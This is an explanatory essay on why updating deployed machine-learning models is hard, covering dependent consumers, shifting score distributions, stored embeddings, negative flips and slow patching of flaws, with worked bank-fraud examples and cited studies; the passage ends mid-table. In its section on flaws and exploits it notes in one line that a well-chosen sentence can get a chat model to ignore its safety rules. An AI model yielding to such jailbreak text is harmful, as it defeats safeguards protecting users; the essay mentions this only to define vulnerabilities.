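# Why updating deployed machine learning models is hard: downstream dependencies, parallel versions and slow security patches

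## What updating a deployed model involves

Updating a deployed machine learning model means changing or replacing it while programs and people are already using its outputs. Banks use such models to score payments for fraud, and software companies use them to write text and code. Owners have reason to update often, because conditions change from those in the training data, better models become available, and people find faults. According to a common account, updating is hard because of everything that has come to rely on the old model, even though the update itself can be as simple as swapping one file for another. The same account holds that slow replacement is a security problem, because it leaves faults that attackers already know about in service for longer.

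A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training program compares the model's outputs with known answers in a body of data and nudges the weights to shrink the error, over and over. One of the simplest designs for catching fraud, logistic regression, first describes a payment by a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ (the amount, the hour, the distance from the last purchase), which engineers call features. It then computes

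p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

where p is the estimated probability of fraud, and the w's and b are the weights. A large language model, which produces text, has billions of weights, but the same holds for it: new weights give new outputs, even if not a line of program code differs. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, as Yan points out in *6 Little-Known Challenges After Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), unless the owner has set the model up to go on learning in use.

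Serving a model means loading it onto a machine and keeping it ready to answer requests. A program sends the details of one case to the model's network address, called its endpoint, and gets an output back. The model is one part of a pipeline, the chain of steps that gathers raw data, turns it into features, runs the model and acts on the result. The rest of the pipeline usually has far more code than the model itself. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google estimate that machine learning code might make up 5% or less of a mature system, and that the rest is "glue code" that carries data into and out of ready-made packages.

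### A bank's fraud model and its consumers

An invented bank, based on parts of real or proposed systems, serves as an example here. Its model gives every outgoing payment a fraud score from 0 to 99. The scale comes from *Transaction risk prevention*, a guide to the fraud tools of the payments company Stripe. By default, Stripe treats a score of 75 or more as high risk and blocks the payment. It treats a score from 65 to 74 as elevated risk and lets the payment through, though on some plans the payment also enters a queue for human review. The invented bank also blocks payments that score 75 or more, but it holds payments that score 65 to 74 until an analyst reviews them.

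Banks have few analysts to check suspicious payments. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes investigators who phone cardholders, mark each suspicious payment "genuine" or "fraudulent", and get through only a few alerts a day. Their labels are then used as training data. Analysts can also have little time. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of Brazil's instant-payment network Pix, uses the network's real limits, which let a bank hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If no analyst has reached it by then, the transfer settles, and the paying bank cannot reverse it. The invented bank has the same time limits.

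The invented bank also uses the fraud model's score as a feature in a second model, which looks for money laundering. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for banks, in which a secondary detection system takes in the signals of a more conservative primary one and corrects its mistakes. The primary system in that proposal might be a set of rules rather than a model like the bank's.

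A consumer is any program, model or person that uses a deployed model's outputs. The fraud team knows about three consumers of its model: the blocking rule, the analysts and the second model. It may not know that a colleague in another department found the scores in a log file and now has a program that uses them to set card limits. Sculley and colleagues call such a program an undeclared consumer, meaning one that the model's owner does not know about.

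### Five changes that people call an update

The behaviour of the bank's system depends on its whole configuration, not just the weights. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) lists six items in a system's configuration: the code, a snapshot of the data, the feature definitions, the weights, the prompt (the written instructions given to a language model) and the computing environment. A change to any of these can give the same payment a different outcome, and people call nearly all such changes "updates".

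**Retraining** keeps the model's design but runs the training again on newer data, which can change any of the weights. Fraud models need this regularly because fraudsters' methods and customers' habits change. *ChequeMark* (2026), a framework for spotting fraud in business deposits made after hours, includes a retraining plan that is not yet in service. Monitoring software would raise an alert when the 30-day average of an accuracy measure fell more than 5% below its baseline. If the responsible people approved, a pipeline would pull 12 months of labelled data, retrain the system's three models, and test them on data kept out of the training.

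**Fine-tuning** trains a model's existing weights further, usually on a smaller, more specific dataset. A bank might fine-tune a general language model on its own complaint letters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts refining models for specific tasks as "post-training", its name for techniques applied after initial training, and finds that gains in capability increasingly come from this stage. Two versions of a model can therefore share the same initial training and still behave differently.

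**Replacement** with a new model is a larger change. The bank might switch from logistic regression to a neural network, or stop training its own model and buy scores from a vendor. The output format may also change. For example, the new scores may run from 0 to 1 or come with different fields.

**Rollback** restores an earlier version, usually because the new one has caused trouble. It works only if the owner has kept the earlier version runnable. *Wactorz* (2026), a system for running AI agents on small networked devices, stores every version of a model and marks the active one with a pointer, so rolling back only requires moving the pointer. A second pointer marks a trial version, which gets the same inputs, but nobody acts on its outputs. For a consumer, though, a rollback is another change. If the bank has spent a month adjusting its money-laundering model to the new fraud scores, restoring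 the old scores disrupts that model again.

Finally, without changing the model itself, the owner can change **what surrounds it**: a threshold, a filter on inputs or outputs, or the standing instructions that a chat model receives before each conversation. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* gives an example. When Stripe detects a wave of fraud against a business, it automatically blocks additional risky payments, then returns the blocking threshold to normal when the wave has passed. Such changes are quick to make and undo, so it matters a lot whether a flaw can be fixed this way or only by changing the weights.

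### Who controls the version

Whether an update reaches a consumer depends on where the model runs. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers and the customer's program reaches them over a network, so the provider controls the version. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that a language model provider can change the weights, safety policies and serving system behind an endpoint without changing its address. The customer's application then behaves differently even though the customer has installed nothing.

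Some providers let customers call a snapshot, a fixed, dated version of a model, by name. This is called pinning. Customers can also call an alias, a more general name that the provider can point to a different snapshot without the caller changing anything. Pinning works only until the snapshot is retired, when the provider stops serving it and calls to it fail. Even before then, the provider may change the filters or serving software around the snapshot.

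Control can also be split between a provider and its customers. Stripe runs the scoring models, but customers on eligible plans can write their own rules based on the scores. Stripe is phasing out its standard blocking rule, which uses an older risk score, and steering customers towards settings that use separate models. Customers can still write their own rules using the old score.

A self-hosted model runs on the user's own machines, either because the user trained it or because its developer published the weights for download. The version changes only when the user replaces the file, though outside events can force the user to do so. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026), which examines why software projects change the ready-made models they build on, traces about 12% of the changes to upstream causes, such as a new version of a software library that no longer works with the old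 model. The developer has less power than a hosting provider. It can publish a corrected model, but as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes of openly released weights, it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

Models built into devices such as phones, cars and cameras are harder to update because each device holds its own copy. The manufacturer may decide which version is current, but that version still has to reach every device, and some are switched off or out of range. Software on the device may also affect whether it switches to the new version, so two identical devices can run different versions at the same time. *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge* (2026) describes a design for computers at the edge of mobile phone networks in which an update agent checks for a newer model after each request. The agent then compares keeping the running copy with shutting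 it down and starting one with the new model.

### Flaws, exploits, patches and mitigations

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a **flaw** in an AI system as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, and includes flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. At the bank, a flaw might be that the model scores a pattern of payments as harmless although it is a standard way of emptying a stolen account.

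Security specialists more often use the term vulnerability. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software faults, defines it in nearly the same words but only for security policies. CERT defines an **exploit** as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if only to prove that the vulnerability exists. An exploit against a model need not be software. A well-chosen sentence may get a chat model to ignore its safety rules, and the fraudster at the bank needs only the right sequence of payments.

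A **patch** is a change that removes a flaw. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, also uses the word for changes that add features. According to the guide, patches matter because only a patch, an update or an upgrade can eliminate a vulnerability completely without removing any of the software's functions.

A **mitigation** makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. If the bank tells its analysts to hold every payment that resembles the fraudster's pattern, it has mitigated the flaw, but the model still scores those payments as harmless. Souppaya and Scarfone use the word more broadly, counting patching as one way to mitigate a risk.

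CERT also distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it, meaning one particular copy running somewhere. A developer may have removed a flaw from the newest version of a model while thousands of instances of older versions still answer requests. Longpre and colleagues found that developers who want to fix a reported flaw need to know the model's name, its version and the access channel (a website, an endpoint or another company's product), but that most reporting systems collect only the name.

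### The argument

With these terms in place, the case that dependence keeps flaws alive comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Consumers rely on properties of a model's outputs that no one has written down.
2. Any replacement of the model changes some of these properties.
3. Replacement is therefore slow, and old and new versions run side by side.
4. Some flaws go away only when a new model replaces the old one.
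5. The old version stays reachable in the meantime.

Conclusion: known flaws in deployed models stay exploitable for a long time.

Suppose the bank discovers the fraudster's pattern and retrains the model on examples of it. The new version scores such payments above 80, but it also puts 900 payments a day in the review band, up from 400, and the team can handle only 450. The money-laundering model, which was trained on the old scores, starts to make more mistakes. So the bank uses the new version for card payments, where volumes are low, and keeps the old one for transfers until it has hired more analysts and retrained the money-laundering model. In the meantime, the fraudster avoids the new version by moving to transfers.

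The story is consistent, but the argument leaves some assumptions unstated. Premise 3 does not follow from the first two unless the owner would rather wait than break something. A bank losing enough money to one fraud might switch overnight and accept the disruption to its review queue. The word "any" in premise 2 is strong and not quite what the argument needs, because a replacement can change many properties harmlessly if no consumer relies on them. Premise 4 covers only some flaws, so the conclusion can cover only those. In premise 5, "reachable" has to mean reachable by an attacker, since an old version that only sorts last year's records overnight may be safe enough where it is.

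How long is "a long time"? The exposure window is the time during which a known flaw can be exploited in at least one version still in service. Say the flaw becomes known at time t₀, a version without it is ready at t₁, and the last version with it leaves service at t₂. If no mitigation shuts attackers out sooner, the window is

t₂ − t₀ = (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁).

Dependence on the old outputs mainly affects t₂ − t₁, the time users take to move. The time it takes to produce a fix, t₁ − t₀, may have quite different causes, and if nobody knows how to remove the flaw, no fix arrives. Dependence doesn't explain all of t₂ − t₁ either. The reasons Souppaya and Scarfone give for delaying a patch in ordinary software include waiting for a scheduled outage, as well as the need to update other programs that interact with the patched one. The conclusion could therefore be true even if dependence is mostly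 not the reason. If a flaw stayed open for two years and the developer needed 23 months of that to find a fix, users' slowness would account for only the last month.

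## How other systems come to depend on a model's outputs

The first premise is that consumers rely on undocumented properties of a model's outputs. There are four main kinds of dependence. A consumer can depend on the output's format, such as its field names, or on the distribution of scores, meaning how many cases fall in each part of the scale. If it stores embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents texts or images, it depends on their embedding space. It can also depend on the model's behaviour, such as its response to a certain prompt, its tone, or how often it refuses requests.

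### Format

A program has to parse an output before using it, which means picking out the parts it needs. The invented bank's blocking rule might look for a field called "score" that holds a number from 0 to 99. If a new vendor's model sends a field called "risk" instead, the program stops with an error, which someone notices within minutes.

It is worse if the vendor keeps the name but changes the scale. A score of 0.83 out of 1 is a valid number below 75, so the rule lets the payment through, along with every other payment that day, and reports no error.

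Yan describes a similar silent failure in a model's inputs. A web team changes the entries in a gender field from "male" to "Male" and adds new options. The pipeline keeps running but replaces unrecognised values with blanks, and the model's predictions get worse. A model that takes another model's labels as input can fail in the same way.

### The distribution of scores

A payment company much larger than the invented bank might handle 1,000,000 payments a day. Its model scores each payment from 0 to 1, and human reviewers check every payment that scores above 0.90. The old model scores 1% of payments above 0.90, so reviewers receive 10,000 a day, and they can handle 12,000. The company then installs a new model that more often scores a fraudulent payment higher than a legitimate one, but it also scores 3% of payments above 0.90. Reviewers now receive 30,000 payments a day, and 18,000 of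 them get no review.

This can leave the company worse off than before, even though the new model is better. Suppose that 4,000 of the old model's 10,000 flagged payments were fraudulent, and the reviewers caught them all. The new model's top 10,000 contain 5,000 frauds, and its top 30,000 contain 6,000. The reviewers can get through only 40% of those 30,000, so if they take payments in order of arrival, they catch about 2,400 frauds a day, 1,600 fewer than before.

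The company can easily fix the review team's problem by raising the threshold to the score that only 1% of payments exceed under the new model, say 0.97. The queue then shrinks back to 10,000 payments, and the reviewers catch 5,000 frauds, more than before.

But other consumers of the score may have copied the old threshold. Suppose another program lowers the card limit of anyone with a payment above 0.90. The fraud team doesn't know the program exists, so nobody updates its threshold, and it now acts on 30,000 payments a day. A finance department chart that counts payments above 0.90 appears to show that fraud has tripled. A money-laundering model that uses the raw score as an input has no threshold to reset, so someone has to retrain it.

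*MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the fraud detection company Feedzai, describes how a score threshold of 0.9 might catch the riskiest 1% of transactions under one version of a model, and 5% or 0.1% under the next. Feedzai's clients set their own thresholds to suit the number of analysts they have or a regulator's limit on false alarms, so a new model can require hundreds of clients to change their thresholds at the same time. According to Correia and colleagues, this leads to "model stagnation", in which worse, older models stay in service because upgrading takes too much work.

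When Feedzai added a third model to a combination of two, it remapped the combined scores so that one client's thresholds would still work. Without the remapping, the scores would have differed greatly from the distribution the client was used to. Because the thresholds did not have to change, the launch came ten weeks sooner. This is a direct estimate of how long a single kind of dependence can delay a better model, but it comes from one update, reported by the company that built the remedy, and the paper does not break the ten weeks down.

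The provider may not know which thresholds its customers use. Sift's *Models in Disguise* (2017), an engineering post by another seller of fraud scores, explains that some customers write their own automation, so the company knows little or nothing about their thresholds. The usual way of comparing models can miss changes that affect these customers. Sift's engineers look first at the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate case. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, but a customer who blocks everything above 0.90 would then block nothing.

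Even small shifts in a model's scores can matter if the review queue is short. Dadok (2018), in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, compares a queue that goes from 20% of traffic to 21% with one that goes from 0.5% to 1.5%. Each grows by one percentage point, but the first team has 5% more work and the second has three times as much as before. Since a customer might use any threshold, Sift starts its pre-launch check by comparing the old and new models at every whole-number score from 0 to 100.

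### Stored embeddings

An embedding model gives similar texts similar lists of numbers. Suppose the bank uses one to search old complaint letters. It runs every letter through the model once and stores the resulting lists in an index. When an employee types a query, the model converts that too, and the search program returns the letters whose lists are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

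cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the old model represents letters about cards as (1, 0) and letters about mortgages as (0, 1), and the new model does the reverse. Each model works on its own, because it gives letters on the same topic the same numbers. But if the bank uses the new model for queries and keeps the old index, a query about cards becomes (0, 1) and brings up letters about mortgages. The program reports no error, because the old and new embeddings have the same length.

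The bank therefore has to recompute the whole index, unless the new model's developers made its embeddings compatible with the old ones or the bank can convert between the two. With 50 million letters and a model that processes 500 a second, recomputing takes about 28 hours. The bank also needs the original letters, and room for a second index while the first is still in use. It also has to review anything else it built on the old lists, such as a classifier trained on them or a rule that treats two letters as duplicates when their similarity exceeds 0.95.

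Sculley and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a table that assigns words to topic clusters changes over time. They suggest using a frozen copy until someone has fully checked the update. However, the frozen copy can go stale, and engineers end up maintaining several versions of the table.

### Behaviour

A program that uses a language model often depends on model behaviour that isn't described in any output field. Suppose a bank uses a language model to draft replies to complaints. The old model apologised three times in every letter, so an employee added "NEVER apologise" to the prompt, which reduced the apologies to one. A new model that follows instructions more closely leaves out the apology.

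Refusals can become part of a process too. If the old model declines to answer 100 distressing letters a day and the bank passes those to its staff, the refusals act as a filter that nobody designed. A new model that refuses 400 letters a day creates extra work for the staff, but one that refuses only 10 may be worse for the bank, because 90 distressed customers now get an automatic reply.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how one such habit, the severity with which language models mark essays, changes between versions. The study used twelve models from four providers and 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked out of 1,000. The rest were in English. Eleven models marked every essay at least three times, using fixed instructions for each language. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, did the same for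 only the Brazilian essays because its provider cut off the study's access before it could mark the English ones. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting any data.

The panel allowed five comparisons between an older and a newer version, all measured on the Brazilian essays. A positive shift means the newer version marks more leniently. Agreement with human marks is scored so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, and larger disagreements lower the score more.

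| Version change | Shift in average mark (out of 1,000) | Change in agreement with human marks (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

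All five shifts were larger than chance could plausibly explain, even allowing for the number of comparisons. They also differed in direction, with Sonnet becoming more lenient in one step and much harsher in the next. If a school had switched between those last two versions, its students' average would have fallen by 133 points with no change in their writing.

The data refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity would shift while agreement with human graders stayed the same to within 0.02. None of the five changes met the test for equal agreement. Agreement clearly moved in four of them, and the Llama result was inconclusive. Users who regularly check agreement therefore have a chance of noticing an update, but they can't tell from a drop in agreement whether marks have gone up or down, or by how much. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays works better. In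 simulations, this detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays.

Improving a model can cause errors in a system that corrects for the old version's flaws. For example, Nova Lite marked 148 points below the human reference on average, and Nova 2 Lite only 23 below. If a school had added 148 points to every mark to correct for Nova Lite, its marks would be 125 points too high on average after the update.

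The study ran all its models on one hosted platform, Amazon Bedrock, so changes in the serving software might account for part of the shifts. The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, and are more useful as a common reference point than as a measure of the correct mark. Neither limitation matters much to the school, which would get different marks whatever the cause.

### Entanglement, correction cascades and undeclared consumers

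In 2015, Sculley and colleagues had already warned of the problem that the Nova example illustrates. If a model receives a badly calibrated signal from another model, it learns to compensate for the error. When someone corrects the signal without notice, the receiving model keeps compensating for an error that is no longer there. They identify three ways such dependencies build up.

A **correction cascade** starts when a team has a model for one problem and needs a solution to a slightly different one. The quick way is to train a small second model that adjusts the first one's output. Suppose the invented bank's fraud model scores payroll runs too high, and the business banking team trains a correction that subtracts 20 points. When the fraud team later fixes the fault, the correction still subtracts 20 points, so a fraudulent payroll run that scores 80 ends up at 60, below the review band.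 Other teams may stack more corrections on top. Sculley and colleagues call the result an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one part more accurate makes the whole system worse. They advise giving the original model the features it needs to tell the cases apart, or building a separate model.

**Entanglement** means that a model's inputs are never really independent of one another. If the distribution of one input changes, the weights on all the others may have to change too. The paper calls this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the bank retrains its money-laundering model on the new fraud scores. The model's weights on country and amount may shift, even though the data on countries and amounts is the same. Its outputs then change, and whoever uses them faces the same problem.

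**Undeclared consumers**, like the program that sets card limits from the bank's logged scores, appear because engineers with a deadline use the most convenient signal they can find. Any change to the model can affect them in ways nobody foresaw, which makes the model harder to change, even to improve it. They can also create hidden feedback loops, as when the card-limit program changes how customers spend and the fraud model later trains on that spending. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to outputs or agreeing on terms of service with each consumer.

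Later accounts by practitioners support much of this. Yan describes a team that removed a redundant column from a shared data table and got an angry email from a consumer it hadn't known about. The team restored the column as a quick fix, which used computing time and delayed its model's daily refresh without benefiting its own system. Feedzai and Sift have a version of this problem because they know who their outside customers are, but not exactly how those customers use the scores.

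*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) also describes a hypothetical case in which ordinary program rules depend on a model's output. A finance department uses a text-recognition model to read receipts, and keeps a blacklist of fake company names such as "G00gle llc.", spelt with zeros. The developers retrain the model on more varied handwriting, which raises its overall accuracy but makes it read those zeros as letters. The model then outputs "Google llc.", which isn't on the blacklist, so the receipt passes.

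These accounts don't show how common such failures are. People are more likely to write about an update that caused problems than an uneventful one, and Feedzai and Sift both described problems that their own tools address. But the accounts come from different companies over more than a decade, and they describe the same mechanism.

### People as consumers

People who work with a model learn when to trust it. An analyst at a bank may know that the fraud model flags too many payments by customers on holiday, and approve them. An update to the model can make this unwritten rule wrong.

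*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of updating a model that people rely on with the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust its predictions for them.

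To test the idea, the researchers built a game in which online workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

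After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the update introduced no new kinds of error. For example, a Marvin that had made mistakes on blue squares might now make them only on small blue squares. These teams did better than teams whose Marvin had not changed. For other workers, the update introduced negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. These teams did worse than teams still using the less accurate version, because the workers had to learn again which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong.

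Bansal and colleagues used an artificial task designed so that no worker could become an expert at it, whereas a doctor can sometimes spot a bad prediction from medical knowledge. On the other hand, the workers found out after every object whether they had been right, and their performance settled again after the disruption. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a patient has come back.

Unlike programs, people can understand an explanation of the change. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports studies with 225 participants in three domains. Telling people how well a model performs on particular groups of cases helped them correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. The results suggest that a note such as "less reliable for elderly patients" could have helped the doctor, but the developer would first have to know which group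 to mention.

### What a declared interface can and cannot fix

Ordinary software has consumers too, and programmers have an established way to protect them. The owner of a program publishes an interface, including a schema that lists the fields, their types and the values they can take. As long as the owner keeps to this interface, they can freely change the code behind it. Why can't the owners of models do the same?

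A schema can check the format of a model's outputs. For example, one that requires whole numbers from 0 to 99 would reject a score of 0.83. *zScore-N* (2026) describes a neural network that replaced a formula for rating the reputation of cryptocurrency wallets. The interface and the range of scores stayed the same, so the partners that use the scores didn't have to reinstall anything. The interface doesn't control how scores are distributed within that range, so the provider compares the distribution with that of the previous release. The provider also reports that retraining from different random starting points changes scores by less than a sixth of a point, and concludes that routine retraining is safe. This result is encouraging, but it tests only the effect of the starting point, and new training data could change the scores more.

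The essay study shows that a model's output can stay in a valid format while the marks it gives change. Sunkavalli asked for marks in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and all twelve models returned valid JSON every time. A program would have been able to read the marks after each of the five version changes, including the one that lowered the average by 133 points.

Sculley and colleagues argue that strict interfaces fall short in machine learning because people turn to it when they cannot state the desired behaviour in program logic without relying on data. Programmers can state exactly what a sorting function should return for any list, but the bank uses a model because it cannot write down the right score for every payment.

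An interface could also include statistical guarantees, such as that about 1% of payments will score above 0.90. Feedzai's remapping does something like this by fitting each version's scores to a fixed reference distribution. But such a guarantee can be harmful when the fraud rate changes. Sift considered defining scores as percentiles of recent traffic, and worked through the case of a shop whose fraud rate rises from 0.95% to 1.5% of orders. A rule that blocks everything above the 99th percentile always blocks 1% of orders, so at least a third of the fraud would get through, however good the model is. Sift chose instead to match the new model's scores to the old model's once, at the switch, and let the scores shift with later changes in traffic.

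Matching the overall score distribution also doesn't prevent shifts within smaller groups. Sift describes customers that set separate rules for each country, blocking perhaps 0.5% of orders in the United States and 0.7% in Germany. Suppose such a shop has 800,000 American orders and 200,000 German ones, so that it blocks 4,000 and 1,400. A new model could keep the total at 5,400 while blocking 3,400 American orders and 2,000 German ones. Germany's rate would then be 1%, and the German team would have over 40% more blocked orders to explain. Sift accepts such shifts because a model can't become more accurate unless some groups' scores change.

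The consumers of a model's outputs can also be hard to find. Sculley and colleagues note that ordinary software has hidden consumers too, so the problem is not unique to machine learning. But compilers and similar tools can trace which pieces of code depend on which others, and comparable tools for data are much rarer. When someone copies a score from a log file, there is no similar record of the dependency.

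The other half of the programmers' solution is to number the versions and let each consumer move when it is ready. Sift also considered this kind of pinning, with customers resetting their thresholds before each move. It rejected the idea, though it granted that a software purist might think it the right answer. Fraud changes quickly, so Sift wanted its customers on recent models, and it expected that none of them would want to keep doing small migrations.

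## Why a more accurate model can still break the systems that use it

The second premise is that replacing a model always changes some properties that consumers rely on. An owner can undo some of these changes, for instance by remapping the scores so that old thresholds still work. Changes in the answers themselves are harder to undo, and they can include negative flips even when accuracy rises, as some workers in the game with Marvin found.

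### Negative flips

Suppose an old model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and its replacement gets 920. Going through the cases one by one might give these counts:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 850 | 50 |
| **Old model wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The 50 cases that went from right to wrong are negative flips, and the 70 that went from wrong to right are positive flips. The number of right answers rises by the difference, 20. It would also rise by 20 with 20 positive flips and no negative ones, or with 100 positive flips and 80 negative ones. An owner therefore can't tell from the gain in accuracy how many right answers the update has broken.

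Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as

NFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(newᵢ ≠ yᵢ and oldᵢ = yᵢ)

where N is the number of cases, yᵢ is the right answer to case i, and oldᵢ and newᵢ are the two models' answers. The term 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. In the example the rate is 50/1,000, or 5%.

The old model is right 90% of the time and the new one is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the old model would be right and the new one wrong in 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2% of cases. The actual rate is 69% of that. Yan and colleagues use this ratio to compare updates between models of different accuracy. In their tests it was always below 100%, because models trained on the same data share many of their errors.

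Some researchers divide the 50 new errors by the 900 cases the old model got right, which gives 5.6%. Srivastava and colleagues add a second measure, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, which here is 30/80, or 37.5%. The other 62.5% will be unfamiliar to anyone who has learned to spot the old model's mistakes.

### Flips from chance alone

Flips occur even when two models differ only in the random weights that training started from. Yan and colleagues compared two such copies of ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies photographs, with the same design and training data. Each got 78.3% of the test images right, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy is right on half of those images, replacing one with the other has a negative flip rate of 5.2% and doesn't raise accuracy.

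Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Many different sets of weights reach about the same average error but make different mistakes. Suppose two odd payments in a bank's data pull the weights in opposite directions, so a fraud model can get either one right but not both. It makes one error either way, and the order of the examples may decide which payment it gets wrong.

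Retraining can change the predictions of simple models too. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of logistic regression models to predict credit risk, using the same 6,000 records and changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 70.5%. The second model in a pair misclassified 5.5% of the cases that the first had got right, and about 22% of its errors were new. In principle, logistic regression has a single best set of weights, so the differences presumably arose because training stopped before reaching it. Many of the cases where the prediction changed were borderline, but in some, one of the models had been confident.

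The seed matters more on some tasks than on others. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five different seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of only a quarter of a percentage point. But two versions disagreed on 5.2% of the questions on average, which implies a negative flip rate of 2.6%. On WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the implied rate is 10.5%. By contrast, the wallet-rating network described earlier gave almost the same scores whatever its starting point.

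An owner can't solve the problem by training several times and keeping the best result. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compared many training runs of one image classifier, identical except for the random seed, on two halves of the same test set. After long training, a run's score on one half was almost unrelated to its score on the other. A run that scores slightly higher has been lucky with those test images and is no more accurate on new ones, so an owner who picks it gets flipped predictions without a real gain in accuracy.

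Real improvements cause flips as well. When Yan and colleagues replaced a small network, ResNet-18, with the larger ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.2%. Out of every 1,000 images, the new network corrected about 93 of the old one's mistakes and made about 49 new ones. Developers can train a new model to preserve the old one's right answers, but ordinary training isn't designed to do this.

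Consumers would have little to lose if flips affected only answers that were close to guesses. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this on five updates within families of openly released language models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the old model's confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers flipped. It was lower for a flipped answer than for a preserved one 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%, where chance would give 50%. The programming result is uncertain because each update had only 10 to 17 flips.

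One of their examples is a word problem about Judy, who teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered 2,925, the result of counting one weekday instead of five.

### Three upgrades of a commercial model

Large language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer after an upgrade may be due to chance. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked each model every question 50 times. They compared three upgrade paths between OpenAI models: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.4 directly to Sol. They changed only the model's name in each request, like a customer who upgrades without changing any other code.

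The 900 questions came from three public tests. SuperGPQA supplied 500 on graduate-level knowledge, Omni-MATH hard supplied 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and IFBench supplied 300 that test whether a model follows precise instructions about its output.

For each question, Xu and Wu compared how many of the 50 answers were right before and after the upgrade. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the share of right answers shifted by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. A shift of 20 points is 10 answers, so a fall from 45 right answers to 41 would not count. They tested significance with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good at the question. They also corrected for the number of questions, to keep the expected share of false alarms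 among the changes to 5%.

As a check, they shuffled the two models' answers to each question together, split them at random into two groups of 50, and repeated the whole analysis. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison, and chance alone produced no reliable changes in at least 95% of the runs. The real upgrades looked very different:

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
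|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
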